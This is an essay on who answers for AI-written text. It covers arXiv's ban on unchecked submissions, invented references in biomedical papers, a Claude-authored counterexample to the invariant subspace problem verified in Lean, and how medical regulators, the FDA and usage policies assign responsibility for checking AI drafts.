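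It is difficult to prove that a particular author hid their use of AI. A tracker by Martin scores mathematics preprints from 0 to 21 for stylistic traces of machine writing, and counts 5 or more as apparent AI writing. These scores can give a reasonable idea of a trend across thousands of papers, but a high score would be poor evidence against one author, who may simply write that way.

Perhaps for this reason, the best-known penalty is for failing to check a model's output, and authors can incur it even if they disclose everything. In May 2026 arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, clarified that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not do this check. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section.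 The code of conduct he cites makes each author who signs a paper fully responsible for all its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Read literally, this makes a co-author who never used a chatbot as responsible for an invented reference as the colleague who pasted it in. The ICMJE is a little less strict, since it expects authors to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' work and to know who did what.

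The ban requires blatant evidence. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include citations to papers that don't exist and comments that the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. The ban does not apply to an author who deletes such a comment but keeps the model's mistaken analysis.

Invented references are still a useful measure, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. In a study in *The Lancet*, described by The Next Web, Columbia University researchers searched for them in 2.5 million biomedical papers with 126 million references. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 rate.

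One in 277 papers is still less than half a percent. Earlier studies estimated that models fabricate between 30% and 69% of the references they generate on biomedical subjects, so far more papers would contain a fake reference if large numbers of authors were pasting in unchecked lists from a chatbot. Most authors must either be checking their references or getting them some other way.

The measure may also become less informative as the tools improve. Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from research tools that retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. These tools almost never invent a reference, but they still cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. An author who relies on such a tool without reading the cited papers will pass a search for fake references, and the errors that mislead readers will be harder to discover.

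Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The volume of submissions supports their doubt. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv, which relies on volunteer moderators, received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, or more than 1,300 a day.

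### A theorem signed by Claude

Mathematicians traditionally expect more of an author than the ICMJE does. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, says that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It also notes that a person can now obtain a mathematical argument from a model without being able to do any of these things. A week later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had generated, and a group of mathematicians set up MathHelm (2026) as a place to discuss such papers.

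On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem with the byline "Claude, Anthropic". The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but may have infinitely many dimensions. An operator moves the points of such a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe spins, for instance, the line through its poles stays in place, so that line is invariant. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

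*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports, citing the paper's closing note, that an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

The proof also has a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. The checking program accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few standard axioms. The result is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's assessment of its own work. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which three different checkers accepted. When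 the auditors deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, the altered proof failed, as it should.

Checking a proof in Lean is far stronger verification than a doctor can give a discharge letter or a reviewer can give a clinical trial. When Andrew Wiles was working on Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he depended on a colleague, Nicholas Katz, to go through the argument. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Historias de la IA* (2026) considers whether Lean could now fill Katz's role. Lean can replace him in checking whether each step is valid.

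### Who answers for the theorem

The ICMJE's criteria don't apply to mathematics papers, but testing this one against them reveals a problem. Claude supplied the idea and much of the text but fails the fourth criterion, which requires authors to agree to be accountable for the work. Anthropic's researchers could agree to that, but they meet the first criterion only if confirming somebody else's proof counts as a substantial contribution to analysing or interpreting it. If it doesn't, nobody qualifies as an author of the paper.

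An earlier episode with the same problem suggests what is missing. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Within days the proof turned out to have a gap they could not close. They withdrew the paper themselves and promised to announce nothing new until other specialists had reviewed the work. Matemáticas y sus fronteras calls their honesty exemplary, and Gallardo is now a leading specialist on the problem. Both had reputations to lose and could change how they worked.

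If someone finds a mistake in the text of Claude's paper, Claude may well repair it. Claude revised an earlier paper of its own, but Anthropic posted the updated version in August 2026 and recorded the change in a changelog. Anthropic is also the best candidate to answer for the December paper, since it chose to release the result, its researchers confirmed it, and its name is in the byline. On Bovens's account of accountability, an organisation can fill this role. Naming a person would still be better, because a mathematician with a question about the third page needs someone who understands it.

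That person need not have found the proof or work for the company that released it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction. He can explain the argument to colleagues, but he has no duty to correct Anthropic's paper.

### What a person still has to vouch for

A proof checker can establish that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement people care about. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a more general class than Hilbert spaces. If the Lean file had defined the space too loosely, the checker might have accepted a correct proof of something mathematicians had known for forty years. Go Check Yourself therefore expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

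The five pages that people read are also a different document from the Lean file. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the two match, and it lists the differences there. For example, the Lean version obtains the operator through a weaker kind of limit than the paper does, and a final estimate differs by a factor of two. Somebody who knows the subject has to judge whether such differences are harmless.

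Lean cannot check whether a paper credits its sources. On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October on a related, easier problem. Claude reused the general idea of building the operator from blocks and found a new way to connect them. The paper acknowledges this, but Lean would have accepted the proof without the acknowledgement. A valid proof also does not settle what readers should be told about the tool. According to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026), Anthropic did not give the exact name of the model, which would fall short of the ICMJE's rule on disclosure.

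A journal could insist that one of Anthropic's researchers sign as the author. It would then have someone to contact, but the byline would credit that person with a discovery that Claude made. Giovanni Mongardi, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), thinks that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. He sees no way to distinguish between a researcher who gets a proof from a model, understands it and writes it up, and one who buys a finished paper and learns its contents. Businesses already sell fake papers. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites an estimate that these businesses account for at least 2% of all research submissions, and warns that a similar business could use AI to produce correct papers.

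Mongardi's comparison is persuasive about credit but less so about accountability, because a person can honestly answer for a proof she didn't discover if she says where it came from and has good grounds for believing it. Authorship has always combined credit and accountability, and the ICMJE reserves it for people who deserve credit and can take responsibility. It would be more honest to separate the two for a paper like Claude's, by stating in the text that a model found the proof and naming a person who will handle questions and corrections.

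Hexagon, a new mathematics repository that also hosts Claude's paper, has partly done this. Its listings use "Contributed by" where a journal would name authors, and carry labels such as "Primarily human-written text" and "Human understanding: all parts". The site does not peer-review papers, and accepting a paper does not mean it has judged the paper correct.

In mathematics, a contributor who understands only part of a proof can still have excellent grounds for saying that the theorem is true. In a drug trial, by contrast, a program can check the author's arithmetic, but somebody has to check the patients' records to find out whether they had the reactions listed in the tables.

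## Rules for clinicians who use language models

Medical regulators, like journal editors, have mostly decided that whoever signs a document is responsible for what a model wrote in it. But a doctor may sign dozens of notes and letters a day, usually with another patient waiting, so it matters a great deal what she has to check and how much time she has to check it.

### Who answers for the decision

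In the United States, state boards license and discipline doctors. In April 2024 their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a policy on AI titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and asks boards to hold her accountable for any harm. The closer a tool comes to practising medicine, the more scrutiny she should expect, so using AI to recommend a treatment should draw more scrutiny than using it to schedule an appointment.

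The boards had little choice but to name physicians, because they regulate licensed physicians and not tools. The FSMB also wants hospitals to train doctors on the tools they buy, show them performance reports and regularly review whether the tools work. But a medical board can't discipline a hospital that ignores this advice. The FSMB has no direct authority over doctors either, and each state can adopt, change or ignore the FSMB's policy. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy Statement* (2025) repeats the FSMB's ethical principles almost word for word and continues to hold doctors responsible for the care they provide.

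The policy drew objections within weeks. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, which favours shared liability, complained that it created a new duty and made physicians "solely liable" for harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised that the FSMB put so much emphasis on physicians. He thought some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, and on developers, although he saw obstacles to suing them.

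Ehrenfeld overstated the policy's effect. "Ultimately responsible" doesn't mean that nobody else is responsible, and boards discipline doctors rather than award damages. But he had reason to worry, because lawsuits and disciplinary cases both depend on whether the doctor met the standard of care, as the lawyer Kristi Kung pointed out to Payne. A patient's lawyer could quote the policy against a doctor whose hospital gave her no choice of tool.

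The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* divides responsibility more explicitly. The council, which regulates doctors in the UK, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. It also expects developers, employers and doctors who created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work. In the invented case of the discharge letter, the junior doctor would answer for signing it, and the vendor would answer for an update that made the model start leaving out allergies. The council can enforce only the doctor's share, since a different regulator oversees medical devices.

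The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* says a doctor should be satisfied that an AI tool is safe and suitable for the patient. A doctor who chose the tool herself might know this, but a junior doctor who found it already installed in the record system probably has to rely on the hospital's assurance.

So far few British doctors have faced complaints of this kind. The General Medical Council received eight in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints without an investigation.

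### What to check and what to record

The FSMB expects a doctor to have her own reasons for following or rejecting a model's advice. If a model recommends switching a pneumonia patient from intravenous antibiotics to tablets and the doctor agrees, she should be able to say why, perhaps because the patient has had no fever for two days and can swallow. Following the recommendation without such a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. If she disagrees, she should document her reason, which should generally be that following the advice would fall below the standard of care.

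A doctor also can't just disregard an output, because the FSMB wants the record to show how she used it or will use it. Documenting this is manageable when a program produces one risk score per patient, but she might ask a chatbot five questions about the same patient and get five long answers, some useless. If she had to account for each answer in the notes, she might stop asking, or stop recording that she had asked.

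The FSMB accepts "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, but says a doctor who uses one should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. She can justify her decision from her own medical knowledge. Interpreting how a language model reached its output is mostly guesswork, since she can't rely on the model's own explanation.

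The most specific rules concern ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write a note or letter from it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires clinicians to check the notes every time they use a scribe, and to correct any errors before the text goes into the patient's record. Some notes need a further check. For example, if the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the other language may have to confirm the translation.

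Hospitals and practices have duties too. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (second version, March 2026) tells them to make sure users approve every output before anyone acts on it. They should also train staff, audit the notes and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. If a patient sues, the hospital may be liable even if the supplier was at fault, because the hospital cannot delegate its duty of care.

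NHS England lets hospitals delete the recording and the transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary. Deletion protects privacy, but it also destroys the only independent evidence of what the patient said. If a patient mentions a reaction to penicillin, the scribe leaves it out and the doctor doesn't notice, then a year later nobody, including an auditor, can tell from the files whether she mentioned it. NHS England does allow hospitals to keep recordings for longer to monitor a tool's accuracy, and a hospital that is serious about its audits will need to do this for at least a sample.

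In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, has given hospitals the job of checking AI tools. In September 2025 it issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and companies. Under this guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool, test it on local data, monitor it in use and report safety incidents confidentially to an independent body. The guidance does not require clinicians to check each output.

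The rules recommend more frequent monitoring for tools that inform clinical decisions than for tools that help with administration or documentation. Checking less often is reasonable for billing software but less so for software that drafts discharge letters. Such software looks like a documentation tool to the hospital, but the family doctor who receives the letter will rely on that letter when prescribing.

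Many hospitals would struggle to evaluate AI tools themselves. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and that small hospitals are likely to trust the vendor's assurances. Among hospitals that used AI, 61% had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had tested it for bias using their own data. Palmieri and colleagues also think it wasteful for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same evaluation. State boards license doctors, so hospitals don't have to assess each doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI.

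The Joint Commission's guidance was not a condition of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, which covers the hospital's procedures and does not validate any particular tool, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Palmieri and colleagues expect that a physician could still cite the guidance in court to argue that the hospital was responsible. If a patient sues a doctor over an AI-drafted letter, the patient might therefore cite the FSMB's policy, and the doctor might respond with the Joint Commission's guidance.

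The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can process images and sound as well as text, is mainly for governments, developers and the institutions that deploy the models. It recommends that governments require independent audits of models in large-scale use and that the results be published. It also warns clinicians about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but it is much less useful to a doctor deciding what to do with a model's draft.

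### What to tell the patient

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) wants physicians to get a patient's consent before using an AI tool in her care, since the tool may take in her data. Physicians should also tell the patient when and how they use AI and what its limits are. They must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves, and can't satisfy this duty by reading out a model's list of risks.

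NHS England does not require explicit consent for an AI scribe, but the clinician tells the patient about it at the start of the session, and the patient can refuse. NHS England also suggests ending the letter with a line stating that a scribe helped to write it and that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for its content. Unlike the disclaimers that some laws require on AI-written messages, this line tells the reader who is responsible.

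The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI want hospitals to notify patients about the use of AI "when appropriate" and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues object that these phrases don't settle the difficult questions. Doctors don't ask patients for permission to use one scalpel instead of another, and it is unclear whether every radiology report needs a notice about AI.

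Disclosure is partly a matter of respect, but it could also improve accuracy if the patient saw the text. The woman in the invented case knew about her hives, so if someone had told her that a model drafted the letter and asked her to read it, she might have noticed that it didn't mention them.

The bodies differ most on who does the checking.

| Body | Who checks what | When | What goes on record | What the patient learns |
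|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB | The physician checks recommendations and AI-written records | No time set | How she used the output, and why she departed from it | When and how she uses AI, and its limits; consent first |
| General Medical Council | The doctor judges each decision she takes with AI | No time set | Reports of incidents that put patients at risk | That AI is in use, other options, uncertainties |
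| NHS England (scribes) | The user checks every note or letter | Before it enters the record | Her sign-off, ideally with a line about the scribe | That a scribe is in use, at the start; she can refuse |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | The hospital checks how the tool performs | Before use, then at intervals that depend on risk | Monitoring results and safety incidents | Notice "when appropriate" |
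| World Health Organization | Independent auditors check widely used models | After release | Published audits | Public information about the tool |

### The FDA's test for decision support

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who spoke to Payne, saw the FSMB's policy as consistent with the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016. Under the Act, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. Thompson recalled that Congress reasoned that the physician still made the decision, so state medical boards already oversaw it.

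The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised twice in January 2026. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, notes or clinical guidelines.
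3. It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations to her, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. Its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, though the agency chooses not to enforce this requirement for some lower-risk products. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients fails the third criterion.

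The fourth criterion makes verification a legal condition. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing from the patient's record.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The decision isn't urgent, the doctor has the training to assess the evidence, and the program reads the radiologist's report, not the image. But the doctor cannot see which details from the record the program used or which most influenced its list. She also doesn't know whether the developer tested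 the program on data not used to build it, or whether the training cases resemble her patients. She cannot review the basis of the recommendations, so the program is a medical device. In another example, the program is not a device. It matches a kidney patient's results to published guidelines and shows the doctor which criteria the patient meets.

A general-purpose language model fits this test badly. When the doctor gives one the same mammogram report and asks what to do next, it will list some options and, if she asks, explain which findings it weighed most heavily. That explanation resembles the information missing from the FDA's example, but it is only the model's own account. The developer also can't easily describe the intended patients, because people use the model for many things besides medicine. And there is unlikely to be a clinical study of how well it chooses follow-up after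 a mammogram.

A developer could get closer to passing by having the model quote a published guideline for each option and show how the patient meets its criteria. The doctor could then check the guideline to see whether the recommendation is justified, which is arguably what matters for the patient, though she would not be reviewing how the model produced it. The FDA accepts alternative approaches as long as the professional can independently review the basis. Quoting guidelines would not fully solve the problem of omissions, since the list could leave out the most important option even if a sound guideline supported every option on it.

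The FDA has given developers little guidance on any of this. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the agency does not address. The guidance does mention machine learning, but only as one of several methods a developer might describe.

A larger weakness of the test is that it concerns what the developer intended and disclosed. The program stays exempt even if a doctor never opens the guideline. The law therefore exempts software partly because a professional can check it, but doesn't require anyone to find out whether professionals do. Palmieri and colleagues trace part of the gap in federal oversight to the FDA's decision to focus on AI that works without a physician in the loop. Covering everything else would take a much larger budget. For the exempted software, the doctor's review has to provide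 much of the scrutiny that a regulator otherwise would.

The rules for software that helps write discharge letters differ by country. The FDA lists software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers among its examples of unregulated decision support, provided that it also meets the fourth criterion. NHS England advises that scribe software which only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but that software which uses generative AI to summarise probably is, because a clinician can easily verify a transcript but a summary is harder to check. Both agencies consider whether users can check the output, but NHS England is more doubtful that they can.

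### Decisions that only a clinician may make

Some laws forbid software to make certain decisions. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may use AI when reviewing requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change the care because it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

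The law lets insurers use software to approve requests. This makes sense because it directs human attention to the decisions where an error would hurt the patient most. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer usually bears most of the cost, but if it wrongly refuses one, a patient may go without a diagnosis.

Illinois has restricted AI in psychotherapy since August 2025. A licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan, and AI may not conduct therapy itself. In Britain, NHS England reminds hospitals that data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

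These laws specify who must decide, but not how carefully. A medical director at an insurer could receive 60 software-drafted refusals an hour, spend a minute on each and approve them all. This would meet the legal requirement that a licensed physician make every decision, but few patients would think she had considered their history.

State medical boards may have to decide which work is reserved for licensed clinicians. In 2024, a policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) recommended that boards examine how their state defines the "practice of medicine", so that they can keep overseeing anyone who provides care, "human or otherwise". Kung wondered whether this meant licensing AI. In 2026 the FSMB set up a group to draft recommendations or model rules, and *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* emphasizes tools that work with little or no physician supervision,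 such as those that renew prescriptions.

### How much checking, and in what time

None of these bodies sets a minimum time for a review or limits how many drafts a hospital may give one doctor. NHS England comes closest, by asking for a check "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but it doesn't define a meaningful review. A family doctor with a scribe could read the note and compare it with her memory of the consultation, which might take a minute. Playing back the recording of a ten-minute appointment would take ten minutes and use up any time the scribe had saved. Doctors who rely on memory, as most presumably will, should check each note before the next patient comes in, because by the evening they may have seen 25 people and confused some of them.

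It is also unclear what the doctor should compare a draft with. The FSMB requires her to make sure records are accurate, but a letter that omits the allergy might contain no false sentences. If accuracy includes completeness, she has to look at the chart, but the FSMB doesn't specify how much of it. She could reasonably argue that the allergy list and the drug chart are enough for a routine discharge. A patient's lawyer could reply that the nurse had recorded the hives only in the nursing notes.

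The FDA has considered time pressure more carefully than the other bodies. It treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that time pressure makes automation bias worse. But Covington points out that the FDA has not defined which decisions are "time-critical". The FDA also considers the decision that the software supports but not the workload of the person making it.

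A discharge letter is not urgent in this sense. If the junior doctor takes three minutes to read a draft and four to compare it with the chart, she needs 77 minutes to check her eleven letters properly and 33 minutes just to read them. If the hospital gives her half an hour at the end of her shift, she has no more chance to review the basis of each letter than a doctor responding to a sepsis alarm, but her signature still counts as a check under the rules.

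## The case for keeping AI to low-stakes tasks under a disclaimer

If the junior doctor has no real chance to check eleven letters, her hospital could choose not to use a model for them. It would use the model only for low-stakes tasks, where an undetected error does little lasting harm, and attach a disclaimer that the text may be wrong, is not professional advice, or needs checking.

The main attraction of this position is that it doesn't depend on anyone being good at checking. The expected harm from a piece of AI-written text is roughly

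chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it in time × harm it then does.

A hospital that relies on a doctor's signature is counting on her to catch most of the model's errors, although that depends on how tired and hurried she is. Someone who holds the low-stakes position can assume that nobody catches any errors, and permit a task only if the resulting harm is tolerable. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one text out of 100. The hospital can accept that without review if the mistake would only send a patient on a wasted bus journey, but not if it could put the patient in intensive care. The model's inability to answer for its work also matters less when errors are small and reversible, because there is little to explain or compensate.

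*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators succeeded early because users could judge the results with almost no effort. With longer and more complex tasks, automation keeps getting cheaper while verification gets more expensive, because errors take longer to show and few experts can spot them. Unless AI is kept to low-stakes tasks, businesses therefore have an incentive to skip the check.

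### Who restricts AI in this way

Health New Zealand's *Generative AI and Large Language Models* tells staff in the public health service not to use language models "for any clinical decisions, or for personalised advice to patients". For other work, they must check the text and acknowledge that AI helped to write it. The original advice also ruled out patient documentation, as McBeth (2023) reported in *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*. Health New Zealand has since endorsed several AI scribes, which write such documentation.

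The NHS relaxed its rule for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, within seven months. In July 2025 the *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited "any clinical activity". By February 2026 the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allowed "clinical administration", even with sensitive information, and prohibited only clinical decisions and work requiring clinical judgement.

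The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives judges in England and Wales a similar list. It lists summaries, presentations and emails as potentially useful applications of AI, but does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis. One of its reasons, that public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning, is weaker now that a model has settled the invariant subspace problem. The other reason still applies, because a judge who asks a chatbot for new information may have no independent way to verify the answer.

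Seven American states have put limits on AI therapy chatbots into law, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026): Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets therapists use AI for reminders, billing and record-keeping, provided they keep full responsibility for the output, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law was meant to protect professionals' jobs as well as patients, according to the state regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

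Medical researchers who favour limits usually want a clinician's review as well. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* recommends that health organisations publish lists of permitted uses, such as drafting noncritical notes, and prohibited ones, such as autonomous diagnosis. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* proposes starting with lower-risk work that takes up a lot of clinicians' time, and making review mandatory. Some workers set limits for themselves. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, participants described high-stakes decisions they would not delegate to AI, going back to primary sources instead.

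### How to sort a task

Whether a task is low-stakes depends on how bad an error could be, whether someone could undo it, how likely anyone is to notice it before it does harm, and whether a person reads the text before it takes effect. A person who reads the text can still miss an error, as the junior doctor did with the letter, and a patient may notice a mistake in a message that nobody at the hospital read. Some institutions group uses of AI by level of risk. The primary care department at the University of Oxford (2025), for example, has three tiers and allows the riskiest uses only in exceptional cases.

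| Task | How bad an error could be | Can someone undo it? | Chance of noticing in time | Who reads it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Usually a wasted trip or missed visit | Usually, by rebooking | Good if the patient also has the date elsewhere | Often nobody |
| General plain-language leaflet | Moderate, but it reaches every reader | Partly, by withdrawing it | Good if a specialist checks it | A specialist, if the hospital insists |
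| Visit summary | Anything from trivial to fatal | Only until someone acts on it | Poor for omissions | A clinician, often in a hurry |
| Differential diagnosis | Possibly fatal | Only if the right treatment still works | Depends on the doctor's own knowledge | The doctor who asked for it |

A wrong date in an AI-written appointment reminder often means only that the patient has to rebook. Some errors are more serious. A patient who misses an urgent cancer appointment could wait weeks for another, and a colonoscopy reminder might give the wrong time to stop eating. A clinic can avoid most of these errors by having ordinary software insert the date and instructions, and using the model only for the wording around them.

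The *Artificial intelligence (AI) policy* of RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, allows staff to draft a generic leaflet on healthy eating with AI if someone validates it before use. A mistake in the leaflet would reach every reader, but the leaflet only has to be checked once. If a dietitian spends an hour checking a leaflet for 5,000 patients, that comes to less than a second per patient, which is less time than any hospital would need to check a discharge letter.

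Rewriting one patient's scan report in plain language is much riskier than writing a leaflet, even if the result looks like one. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* warns that mishandling the phrase "cannot exclude malignancy" can reverse a report's meaning. A patient who reads that the scan found no cancer may not come back for the next scan. The review recommends that a clinician approve every rewritten report before the patient sees it.

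Writing a visit summary is not a low-stakes task if nobody catches the errors, even though it looks like clerical work. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner tells her doctor that her stools have turned black, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and the AI summary leaves this out. The next doctor reads the summary and renews the prescription. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that errors in documentation and handover summaries may go undetected and influence later decisions, and that models can repeat an early inaccuracy in subsequent notes. Mistakes in drafts also seem common. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* cites an analysis of 200 AI-drafted notes in which clinicians frequently corrected factual details. Even so, both Health New Zealand and NHS England allow AI scribes to write visit summaries.

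A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Both health services rule out general-purpose models for clinical decisions, but the four criteria don't count so clearly against this use. The doctor reads the list before anything happens to the patient. If she writes her own list first and then asks the model what she has missed, she is roughly no worse off when it omits something, and an irrelevant suggestion takes some thought or perhaps leads to an unnecessary test. If she asks the model first and it leaves out a blood clot in the lung, she may never think of it. A ban on AI diagnosis is easier to write than a rule that doctors must make their own list first, but it also prohibits the safer use.

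### Why administrative work can be high-stakes

Tasks are called "administrative" because of who usually does them, regardless of the consequences of a mistake. According to NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, clinicians and medical secretaries will use Copilot to help draft letters, and ward clerks will use it to help with discharge. The discharge letter in the invented case could easily count as clinical administration.

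NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* tells patients that the tool "will not directly impact your care" and staff that they cannot rely on it to inform treatment decisions. But hospitals write to family doctors largely to inform treatment decisions. NHS England also says Copilot should not access patient record systems, which prevents it from collecting the facts itself but doesn't stop a clerk from pasting them in. RDaSH, which follows the national rules on Copilot, lists writing discharge instructions for an identified patient as an inappropriate use. A clerk there could reasonably be unsure whether a discharge letter counts as care, which is prohibited, or as permitted administration.

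The judges' list has a similar weakness. A summary that leaves out a witness's retraction could mislead a judge as badly as poor legal research. The guidance therefore requires judges to read the underlying documents as well, which protects the parties but loses much of the time the summary saved.

It would be safer to classify a text by who will act on it and what they might do if it were wrong. Most billing queries are low-stakes by this test, but a letter listing a patient's medicines is not.

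### Lists, terms of use and refusals

Hospitals mostly enforce limits through lists of permitted and prohibited uses, which work best when they give examples. RDaSH allows a clinician to ask Copilot which exercises best help patients on olanzapine, an antipsychotic, to lose weight, if she checks the sources. She may not ask for a weight-loss care plan for a named patient. This distinction is easy to remember, but she could describe the patient in detail without naming him, and the answer might still guide his care. NHS England warns that staff might use Copilot beyond its intended purpose and tells organisations to monitor this.

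Model providers also restrict how their models are used. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users mistakenly thought the chatbot would stop giving such advice. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability and notes that people can still ask the same questions.

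OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, instead prohibit "building or offering" tools that give other people such advice without a professional's involvement. The new wording covers a company that sells a symptom checker, but apparently not someone who asks ChatGPT about her own rash. The policies also forbid users to imply that the AI has professional credentials, or to automate high-stakes actions in medicine, law and other sensitive areas without human review. Users who break the rules may lose access.

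Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review a high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved. In medicine, high-risk recommendations include diagnoses, dose changes and interpretations of someone's test results to advise on treatment. General information is exempt, as are internal drafts and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given.

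Under this policy, the leaflet on healthy eating needs no review. A differential diagnosis needs review if it goes straight to the patient, but probably not if a doctor only uses it as background for her own decision. The NHS rule for Copilot would forbid even the doctor's use, because it limits the kinds of thinking staff may hand over to the tool, whereas Anthropic is mainly concerned with what reaches the patient. Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions entirely in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for partial approvals.

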